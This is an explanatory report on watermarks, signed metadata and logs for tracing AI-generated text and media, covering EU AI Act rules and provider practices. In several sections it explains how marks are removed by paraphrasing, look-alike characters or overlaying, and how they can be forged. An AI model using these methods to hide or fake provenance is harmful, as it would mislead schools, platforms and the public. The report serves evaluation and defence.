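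Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that log matching worked well after one paraphrase. After five successive paraphrases, the best of the rewritten versions cut its accuracy to about 50%, with little loss of fluency. They also reported that forgery could reduce its performance to zero. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a match may be missed because the rewriting destroyed the original meaning, in which case the attack fails a requirement to preserve meaning, or because the search overlooked a faithful paraphrase. Krishna and colleagues add that attackers can't practise on a private log as they can on a published watermark. However, whoever generated the text already has the log entry it would be matched against.

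For images, audio and video, a provider can store fingerprints, which are short codes that are similar for similar files. Unrelated files sometimes share a code, so Young and colleagues recommend that matches be reviewed by hand and that providers use fingerprints for forensic work, not for public results.

The table compares the three kinds of evidence for free-form text.

| What happens to the text | Signed metadata | Watermark | Log match |
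|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes it unchanged | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Someone paraphrases it once | Lost | Mostly lost in short texts | Mostly kept |
| Someone paraphrases it five times | Lost | Almost all lost in short texts | Often lost |
| The text is code | Lost when pasted | Faint from the start | Kept if long and unchanged |
| Another company's model wrote it | None from this provider | None from this provider | None from this provider |

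### Several watermarks in one text

The 30 tournament rounds of SynthID-Text are layers too, because each round adds its own signal to the same word. Researchers call such a combination of layers an ensemble. *More Haste, Less Speed*, from February 2026, found that making every layer as strong as possible weakens the ensemble.

A strong layer leaves less choice for later layers, as the 60/40 choice between "overcast" and "grey" shows. If "overcast" scores 1 in the first round and "grey" scores 0, the round raises the probability of "overcast" from 60% to 84%, which leaves less choice for the second round. If the scores are reversed, "grey" rises from 40% to 64%, and if they are equal, nothing changes. Averaged over these cases, the chosen word scores 1 in the first round 62% of the time and in the second round 60.6% of the time. An unmarked word would score 1 half the time.

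*More Haste, Less Speed* weakens each layer by blending its probabilities with the ones it started from, for example 80% to 20%. The probability of "overcast" then rises to only 79%, and the two rounds score 59.6% and 58.9%. The second round loses half as much as it did without blending. The strong version is still ahead after two rounds. The weaker version leaves more choice for later layers, but it overtakes the strong one only when there are enough layers to use that choice. For one of the three schemes tested, a single strong layer caught 86.6% of marked texts and a single weak one 77.1%. With five layers, the strong version caught 91.8% and the weak one 93.7%.

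The gains in detection are small. For SynthID-Text with 250 tokens and a false positive rate of one in 10,000, weaker layers raised detection from 88.4% to 90.5% on one small model and from 83.2% to 87.4% on another. On a 70-billion-parameter model, detection rose from 58% to 65%, though that test used only 96 texts. The blending does not reduce text quality, because it still preserves the model's probabilities on average.

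The extra strength hardly mattered against rewriting. After a GPT model rephrased the texts, detection was 12.7% with full-strength layers and 13.0% with weaker ones, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. All 30 rounds take their seed from the same preceding words, so changing one of those words disrupts every round. The many layers therefore help detect intact text but are little harder to remove than a single layer. The split-key design of Milis and colleagues has the same limit.

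### When one watermark erases another

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (*Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, May 2026) tested what happens when different people watermark the same image in turn, using eight schemes for the original mark and six for the overlay. For schemes that mark a finished image, applying the same scheme again usually damaged the first mark most. With three of these schemes, it cut detection of the first mark to almost zero while the new mark stayed readable, so the last person to mark the image could claim it.

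Two of the schemes held up better, but a watermark can lose its message and still be detectable. In the full attack on one of them, the detector found a mark in 99% of the images but read only 75% of the message bits correctly, where guessing would get 50%. That is enough to show that somebody marked the image, but not to recover an ID that points to a signed record.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarks and 26 overlays, reached a partly different result. Most watermarks survived an overlay by a different method but not by their own. Schemes that use a secret key could survive a second application under another key, although only one was strongly resistant. Both studies found that repeating the same method is the main danger.

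Abud and colleagues found that watermarks the model builds in while it generates the image were almost immune to a second mark, with one exception, whereas Bulychev and colleagues erased both of the ones they tested. One overlay method did that damage and the other five had little effect, so that method may explain the disagreement. Abud and colleagues also suggest deliberately giving an image two marks, one to show ownership and one for tracking. They did not test this, and they warn that each extra mark changes the picture a little more.

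These results carry over to text only loosely. Adding a second watermark to a finished essay requires changing its words, which damages the first watermark whether or not the new words carry a mark. Two watermarks added at the same time have to share the same word choices. Bulychev and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding several watermarks to text made detection less accurate.

### A robust mark with a fragile one

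A robust watermark can make a false statement look genuine, as happened when Pang and colleagues reversed the meaning of marked texts by changing a word or two. Feng, Zhang and colleagues designed a system called Cocktail to expose such changes (*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, 2026).

Cocktail divides the rounds of a SynthID-style tournament between two watermarks with separate keys. The robust one takes its seed from a single preceding token, so an edit spoils only about two positions. The fragile one takes its seed from the whole text so far, so an edit spoils every position after it. The detector reports the text as intact if both scores are high and as tampered with if only the robust score is high. If the robust score is low, it reports no watermark regardless of the fragile score.

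The researchers tested this on texts from two open models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, scoring up to 300 tokens. They replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random or had a model reverse the sentiment. With a 1% rate of false tampering alarms, Cocktail flagged 89.5–100% of the altered texts, while none of four ordinary watermarks flagged more than 23.1%.

The two marks are useful together only because they respond differently to the same edit. Cocktail detected 88% of the tampering when the fragile mark's context was 200 characters long, but only 7% when Feng and colleagues shortened it to 40.

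Adding a second mark leaves the first with less influence over word choice. With the rounds split equally, the detector recognised 79–82% of paraphrased texts, compared with 85–91% for SynthID-Text alone. Giving the robust mark four rounds in every five raised this to 83–92% and reduced tamper detection only slightly. All these figures would probably be lower in a deployed system, because the test version of SynthID-Text used one preceding token instead of the published four, and each paraphrase changed either the wording or the order, but not both.

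Cocktail also deals with the look-alike letters described earlier. It converts odd characters and spacing to a standard form before computing any seed, both when the model writes and when the detector reads. After the researchers swapped 30% of the eligible characters for look-alikes, the detector still recognised every text and wrongly reported tampering in 1%. When they standardised the text only at detection, it recognised 99.6% but caught just 43.5% of real tampering. An older design, which hid a digital signature in the text, did much worse on unedited texts. The signature failed on 91.1% of them because the software split them into different tokens when it read them back.

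Cocktail's detector may miss a change in the last sentence, because most of the fragile signal stays in place. Correcting a typo in the first sentence may trigger the same verdict as reversing the argument. The fragile mark also does not make removal any harder, since a paraphrase that destroys the robust mark leaves a text that the detector reports as unmarked. A provider that kept a log could compare the text with the stored original and see exactly which words had changed, which Cocktail cannot show.

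### Adaptive layering

No published study appears to define or test layering that adapts to the setting or to observed attacks. The closest work is by Young and colleagues, who propose that organisations facing a high risk of abuse could explore using signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and check them in sequence "as needed". They did not run such a system.

Some of the parts exist. A provider could choose Cocktail's split between robust and fragile rounds separately for each product, though Feng and colleagues tested only three fixed splits. *More Haste, Less Speed* mentions but does not explore a watermark whose strength varies with the model's certainty from word to word. The Adaptive watermark that Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked is a simple version of this, but it is a single mark that does not respond to attackers.

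Changing the layers over time would cause the same trouble as replacing keys, because the detector would have to try every past combination on a text of unknown date.

The provider would also have trouble seeing the attacks it was supposed to respond to, because a text whose watermark has been removed looks like ordinary human writing. A second layer could reveal some of them. If 1,000 submitted texts matched the log but 400 had no detectable watermark, the provider would know that editing or removal was common and could investigate how people were doing it. It would still learn nothing about rewrites that defeated both layers. A fair test of adaptive layering would include attackers who know the rule for changing layers and compare the system with a fixed set of layers at the same overall false positive rate.

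## Matching the protection to where the text is used

European law now partly settles how many layers a provider needs. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make the mark detectable. The Act does not prescribe a technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, supplies the details. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and may face more requests for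 information from the authorities.

### When one layer is enough under the Code

The Act requires a marking scheme to be effective, meaning that people can get a result and understand it; reliable, meaning that it works on unaltered content; robust to edits and attacks; and interoperable with other companies' schemes. According to the Code, no single technique currently meets all four requirements, especially for content that can spread online. Signatories must therefore put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio and video, and on text inside a file format such as PDF or Word. A company may use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that this works at least as well.

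The Code treats logs as optional and never sufficient alone. This fits poorly with the tests by Krishna and colleagues, in which a log recognised far more paraphrased answers than a watermark did. The Code's reservations about logs concern privacy, cost and scale. It also requires companies that keep logs to let users control what is logged, so someone planning to deceive others may be able to keep a text out of the log.

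One layer is enough in two cases, for different reasons. The first is a physical product that generates mainly instructions in a closed environment, with technical measures that stop the output from leaving. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a car's navigation system as an example. Anyone who wanted to pass off its directions as human writing would first have to get them out of the car. This threat is too weak to justify a second layer, so metadata is enough, and the Code waives its robustness requirement.

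The other case is free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer. Anyone might attack it, including well-equipped attackers, and the Code accepts a single layer only because plain text cannot carry metadata. That layer is the watermark, which still has to be robust. The carmaker's exception depends on its safeguards, so its product would need a second layer if it added a button that sends directions to a phone. A chatbot company's exception will last, whatever its safeguards, until somebody finds a second technique that works on plain text.

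The same text can fall under both rules. A report that Claude writes into a Word file needs two layers, but if an employee pastes a paragraph of it into a chat, that paragraph keeps only the watermark.

The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. According to the Code, this limit is likely to fall. Under the Commission's guidelines, source code and messages that only machines read don't need a mark, nor do technical documents that stay inside a company, if the company has safeguards against their misuse. Providers also needn't mark text that their system has only corrected, lightly polished or translated, but they must mark summaries and substantial rewrites.

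### Who gets the detector, and who sets the test

A company that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark does not comply with the Act. Measure 2.1.2 of the European Commission's Code makes public access to the detector the default wherever the public may see the content. For watermarks in free-form text, companies may restrict access because the detector's results may mislead people. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and they must lift the restriction once more reliable detectors become standard. The split-key design of Milis and colleagues is one possible way to make a text detector public.

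The same measure entitles users to a digitally signed copy of each result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text. An accused student could use the hash to check that the school tested the essay they handed in. Companies must also delete submitted texts immediately after the check. This protects the writers but makes it harder for a company to notice someone submitting successive versions of the same text.

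Measure 3.3, on robustness, lists word replacement, look-alike characters, paraphrasing and round-trip translation among its examples of "typical processing", though researchers usually study them as attacks. If a company had to detect paraphrased text as well as unaltered text, SynthID-Text would fail, as the tests by Huo and colleagues showed. But the requirement applies only as far as it is technically feasible. The guidelines also let companies take cost into account and don't oblige them to use experimental methods. A company could therefore probably decline to use a meaning-based watermark such as SAMark because it is expensive and still experimental.

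Each company decides which malicious attacks are plausible for its content. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false positive rate or attacker budget. Measure 4.2 requires tests under realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards, but companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and outside testers are optional. One signatory could test against a student swapping words with a thesaurus and another against a rewriting model trained on its own published algorithm, and both could report a good result. The authorities can ask to see the test documents, so they could still insist on tests against a stronger attacker.

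### The dates

The duty to mark now covers both new and existing systems. It began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and those already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). Marking existing text is rarely feasible, since watermarking a finished essay means changing its words. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Hamamoto's *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (2026).

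By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, agree on a standard way to pass queries to each other, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

The choice affects honest writers. Suppose a school has to run every essay through 20 companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. About 2% of human-written essays would then be falsely flagged at least once. A signpost avoids most of these false flags by directing the school to a single detector. But anyone can read a signpost, including someone who wants to remove it.

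### Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that watermark their text, going back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way yet to limit it to one region. It also covers Claude's text on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With six of the older models, a developer who changes the default configuration may lose the watermark without meaning to.

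Anyone can check the signed metadata on Claude's files with a free tool, while the text detector is still in private preview. This makes sense because attackers could use a detector's results to learn how to weaken the watermark, but they can't learn that from checking a signature.

Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". The company also marks more than the law requires, since it watermarks Claude's translations, which the guidelines exempt. CREATe, a copyright research centre, notes that the exemption doesn't prohibit marking, and considers it reasonable, at scale, not to separate text Claude wrote from text it only contributed to. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes Anthropic's policy as narrower than the press coverage suggested.

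Google uses SynthID in most of the text, images, audio and video that its AI generates, according to Information Age. Its published text detector returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". Hamamoto reports that Google warns in its documentation that the watermark works less well on factual answers, that the detector's confidence drops after heavy rewriting or translation, and that Google did not design the watermark to directly stop motivated adversaries.

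OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its watermark, textGrain, goes into text that eligible users generate in the EU, and developers anywhere can switch it on for their own products, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An essay that ChatGPT writes in London would normally have no mark, even if its reader is in Paris. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Hamamoto cites press figures from OpenAI's own tests, in which replacing one word in ten with a synonym cut detection from about 92% to 66%. For images, OpenAI combines signed metadata with a SynthID watermark and offers a public checking tool.

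### What an unmarked text proves

How much a missing mark shows depends on how many AI-written texts keep theirs.

Suppose that 40% of the texts a reader receives are AI-written and that 55% of those still have a detectable mark. Of 1,000 texts, the detector flags 220 of the 400 AI-written ones and misses 180. If it flags none of the 600 human texts, 780 texts go unflagged, and 180 of them, or 23%, are AI-written. A negative result therefore modestly lowers the chance that a text is AI-written, from 40% to 23%.

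A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it flags 6 of the 600, and 220 of its 226 flags (97%) are correct. Detecting a mark multiplies the odds of AI involvement by 55, while failing to detect one only about halves them.

The next table again assumes that 40% of texts are AI-written, but varies how many of those keep their mark. It uses the rates reported for OpenAI's detector, which were 92% on untouched text, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced, and 17% after a quarter were changed. These rates come from separate news reports, and the texts may have differed in length.

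| AI-written texts that keep a detectable mark | Chance that an unmarked text is AI-written |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5% |
| 66% | 18% |
| 55% | 23% |
| 17% | 36% |
| 0% | 40% |

These averages also don't show that the 220 texts the detector caught include most of those pasted unchanged, while the 180 it missed include most of those whose users tried to hide their origin. A reader who can check only one company's watermark would miss even more. If half of the AI-written texts came from other companies, the detector would flag 110 instead of 220, and 33% of the unflagged texts would be AI-written.

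### Six settings compared

The right number of layers depends on who would want to remove or fake a mark, and on which mistake does more harm.

| Setting | Likely attacker | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false accusation | Is one layer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | A student with one essay and a second chatbot | An undeserved grade | A misconduct finding against an honest student | To start an inquiry, but not to decide one |
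| Labels on a platform | Usually nobody | An unlabelled post | A writer mislabelled in public | Yes, if the label is worded cautiously |
| Filtering training data | Usually nobody | Some synthetic text in the data | A useful document thrown away | Yes |
| Bulk spam | A firm with thousands of marked texts | One more fake review | A genuine review taken down | Only against careless spammers |
| Influence campaign | A funded team that can run its own models | Misled voters | A real movement dismissed as fake | No, and neither are several |
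| Messages between software agents | Someone who forges or alters messages | An agent obeys a false instruction | An agent refuses a valid one | Yes, if the layer is a signature |

### Coursework

The school, unlike the student, can apply to use the detector, and access is free under the Code. One layer of protection will catch many students who paste an answer unchanged, as long as the essay is long enough and the school can check for the watermark of the company whose model wrote it.

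A positive result is not enough for an accusation, because the watermark may be in an honest student's work. For example, a student might research and write an essay in Polish, then have Claude translate it into English, while a classmate has Claude write a whole essay and another company's chatbot reword it. If the school finds a strong watermark in the first essay and no Claude watermark in the second, relying on the detector would lead it to accuse the wrong student. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that some Claude users already worry that others will take a mark in their writing to mean that the AI did all the work.

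A second watermark wouldn't help here, since it would be in the translated essay too. The school needs a record of how the student worked, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation about the argument. The Polish draft would clear the first student. The classmate would have trouble producing drafts, but nothing in the classmate's essay would raise suspicion, so the school would have to ask everyone for them. A school that cares most about catching evasion may do better to hold some assessments under supervision.

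### Labels on platforms

A social network that labels AI-written posts faces few attackers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's content has no duty to label it under the EU's AI Act, but the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks. The largest platforms can use these marks to meet the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.

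Detector access is a practical obstacle for platforms. Anthropic's preview lists regulators, media and schools among the eligible organisations but not platforms, although the Code encourages providers to offer detection directly inside platforms. Length is also an obstacle, because many posts are shorter than 200 tokens and need no mark, so a platform would mostly be labelling long articles.

If people write 10 million long posts a day on a platform and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the platform mislabels 10,000 human posts every day. The wording of the label matters as much as the error rate. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office using Claude only to clean up a human draft could end up with an AI signature on it. Labeling that text "AI-generated" would be wrong, but "an AI tool may have processed this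 text" would be accurate. With the second wording, one layer is enough.

A platform that shows authors the label as soon as they post also gives them a yes-or-no detector. This may not matter much for routine labels, because a successful attack removes only the label.

### Filtering training data

A developer who wants to keep synthetic text out of training data faces ordinary editing more than deliberate removal, and each false positive removes only one document out of billions. The developer can therefore use a much looser threshold than a school could. If someone randomly changes one in five tokens of the earlier 200-token text, which scored 6.5, a watermark with a context length of 4 keeps about a third of its signal and the score falls to 2.1. A threshold of 4 misses this text, but a threshold of 1.64 catches it while wrongly flagging about 5% of human documents.

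Losing 5% of the human text does little harm if the losses are spread evenly across kinds of documents. They might not be, because repetitive writing such as contracts can score higher by chance than formulas predict. A developer should check which kinds of documents the filter removes before applying it to everything.

One layer is enough, but it covers only part of the AI-generated text. Providers hold their own keys, and Anthropic's list of eligible groups includes no rival developers, so each company can mainly filter out its own model's text. Most AI-generated text from before August 2026 is also unmarked and will stay that way.

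### Spam and influence campaigns

A firm that orders fake reviews in bulk can have them reworded cheaply. It may also be able to use the shopping site as a kind of detector, by seeing which reviews the site deletes and which it leaves up. A watermark test on single reviews will catch only firms that don't rewrite them.

Pooling the reviews from one source is more effective, and it weakens the case for exempting short texts. If reviews of only 100 tokens carried the same faint signal as the 500-token reviews in the earlier example, a hundred of them together would still score 4.6, above a threshold of 4. Under the 200-token exemption, these reviews would have no watermark signal to pool. Anthropic says that its watermark applies to all text from supported models, which would allow pooling. The site would still need other evidence, such as shared payment details, accounts or posting times,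 to know which reviews belong together.

A funded influence campaign has more money and more to lose from exposure. It can hire writers and run an open model on its own computers, so its text contains nothing that any provider's layers can detect. The European Commission's list of signatories includes neither Moonshot, which makes the strongest open model, nor xAI, which makes Grok. Companies that offer their systems in the EU must mark output whether or not they sign, but the law cannot make a campaign use a marked system.

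Watermarks can also help such a campaign. It could add a watermark pattern it has learned to invented text, or have a chatbot reword a genuine document and present the watermarked version as proof that the original was fake. An investigator who treated the watermark as decisive would then discredit real people. The signed detection results in Measure 2.1.2 offer some protection because each result includes a hash that ties it to one exact version of a text, so the owner of the genuine document can show that theirs is different.

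Platforms and governments therefore have to trace a campaign through its accounts, money and infrastructure. A watermark may still expose a careless contractor who pasted text from a chatbot that watermarks its output, and a provider may recognise the campaign in its own usage records. Both depend on luck, so finding neither is not reassuring.

### Messages between software agents

Software agents increasingly exchange messages with each other, for example when a travel agent program asks a hotel's system for a room. The receiving system normally has to verify who sent the request and whether anyone changed it on the way, not whether a language model wrote it. The likely attacker is someone who can insert or alter messages. A watermark is poor protection here because the messages are short and structured, which leaves a model few choices of wording.

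Unlike a pasted paragraph, a message between two programs can carry extra data, so the sender can attach an ordinary digital signature. One signature is enough to show who sent the message and reveal any change to it, as long as the sender's key stays secret. If an attacker takes over the sending agent, the forged requests will also have valid signatures. Limits on what each agent may buy or approve reduce that damage better than a second mark would.

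The guidelines exempt messages of this kind from the marking rules only as long as no person sees them. When the hotel's agent emails the guest a confirmation, the rules for AI-generated text apply because the reader is human. A company that uses the same system for both kinds of message has to either separate them or mark them all.

### Questions for choosing layers

A provider or an organisation that relies on its marks can work through these questions in order.

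1. Could the likely attacker use an unmarked model instead? If so, no layer will stop that attacker, and effort is better spent on evidence from outside the text, such as accounts or drafts. The remaining questions apply only if there are also careless or honest users whose text is worth recognising.

2. What will happen to someone after a positive result? A training filter can tolerate a false positive rate of 5%. A misconduct panel can't, and it needs evidence of a different kind as well.

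3. Can the content leave the system that generated it? If technical measures keep it inside a product, one layer of metadata is enough.

4. Will the text stay in a format that carries metadata until it reaches the reader? If it will, sign it, and add a watermark in case someone copies the words out. If people will paste it, rely on the watermark.

5. Is there enough text, and did the model have enough choice of words? If the answer is no, as with code or a two-line reply, a watermark will show little. Pooling texts from one source may help, as may a log for long documents that people copy unchanged.

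6. How much will ordinary users edit before anyone checks? The provider should measure detection on text with that much editing, at the lengths people actually submit.

7. Would a second layer catch texts that the first one misses? Only a test of both on the same texts can show this.

8. Who can see the detector's answers? If authors can see them before submitting, the tests in question 6 should assume that people will keep editing until the mark is gone.

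9. What will happen to text without a mark? If the plan is to accept it as human writing, no layer will do wherever people have a reason to hide their use of AI. The plan has to change, for example by asking every author for drafts.
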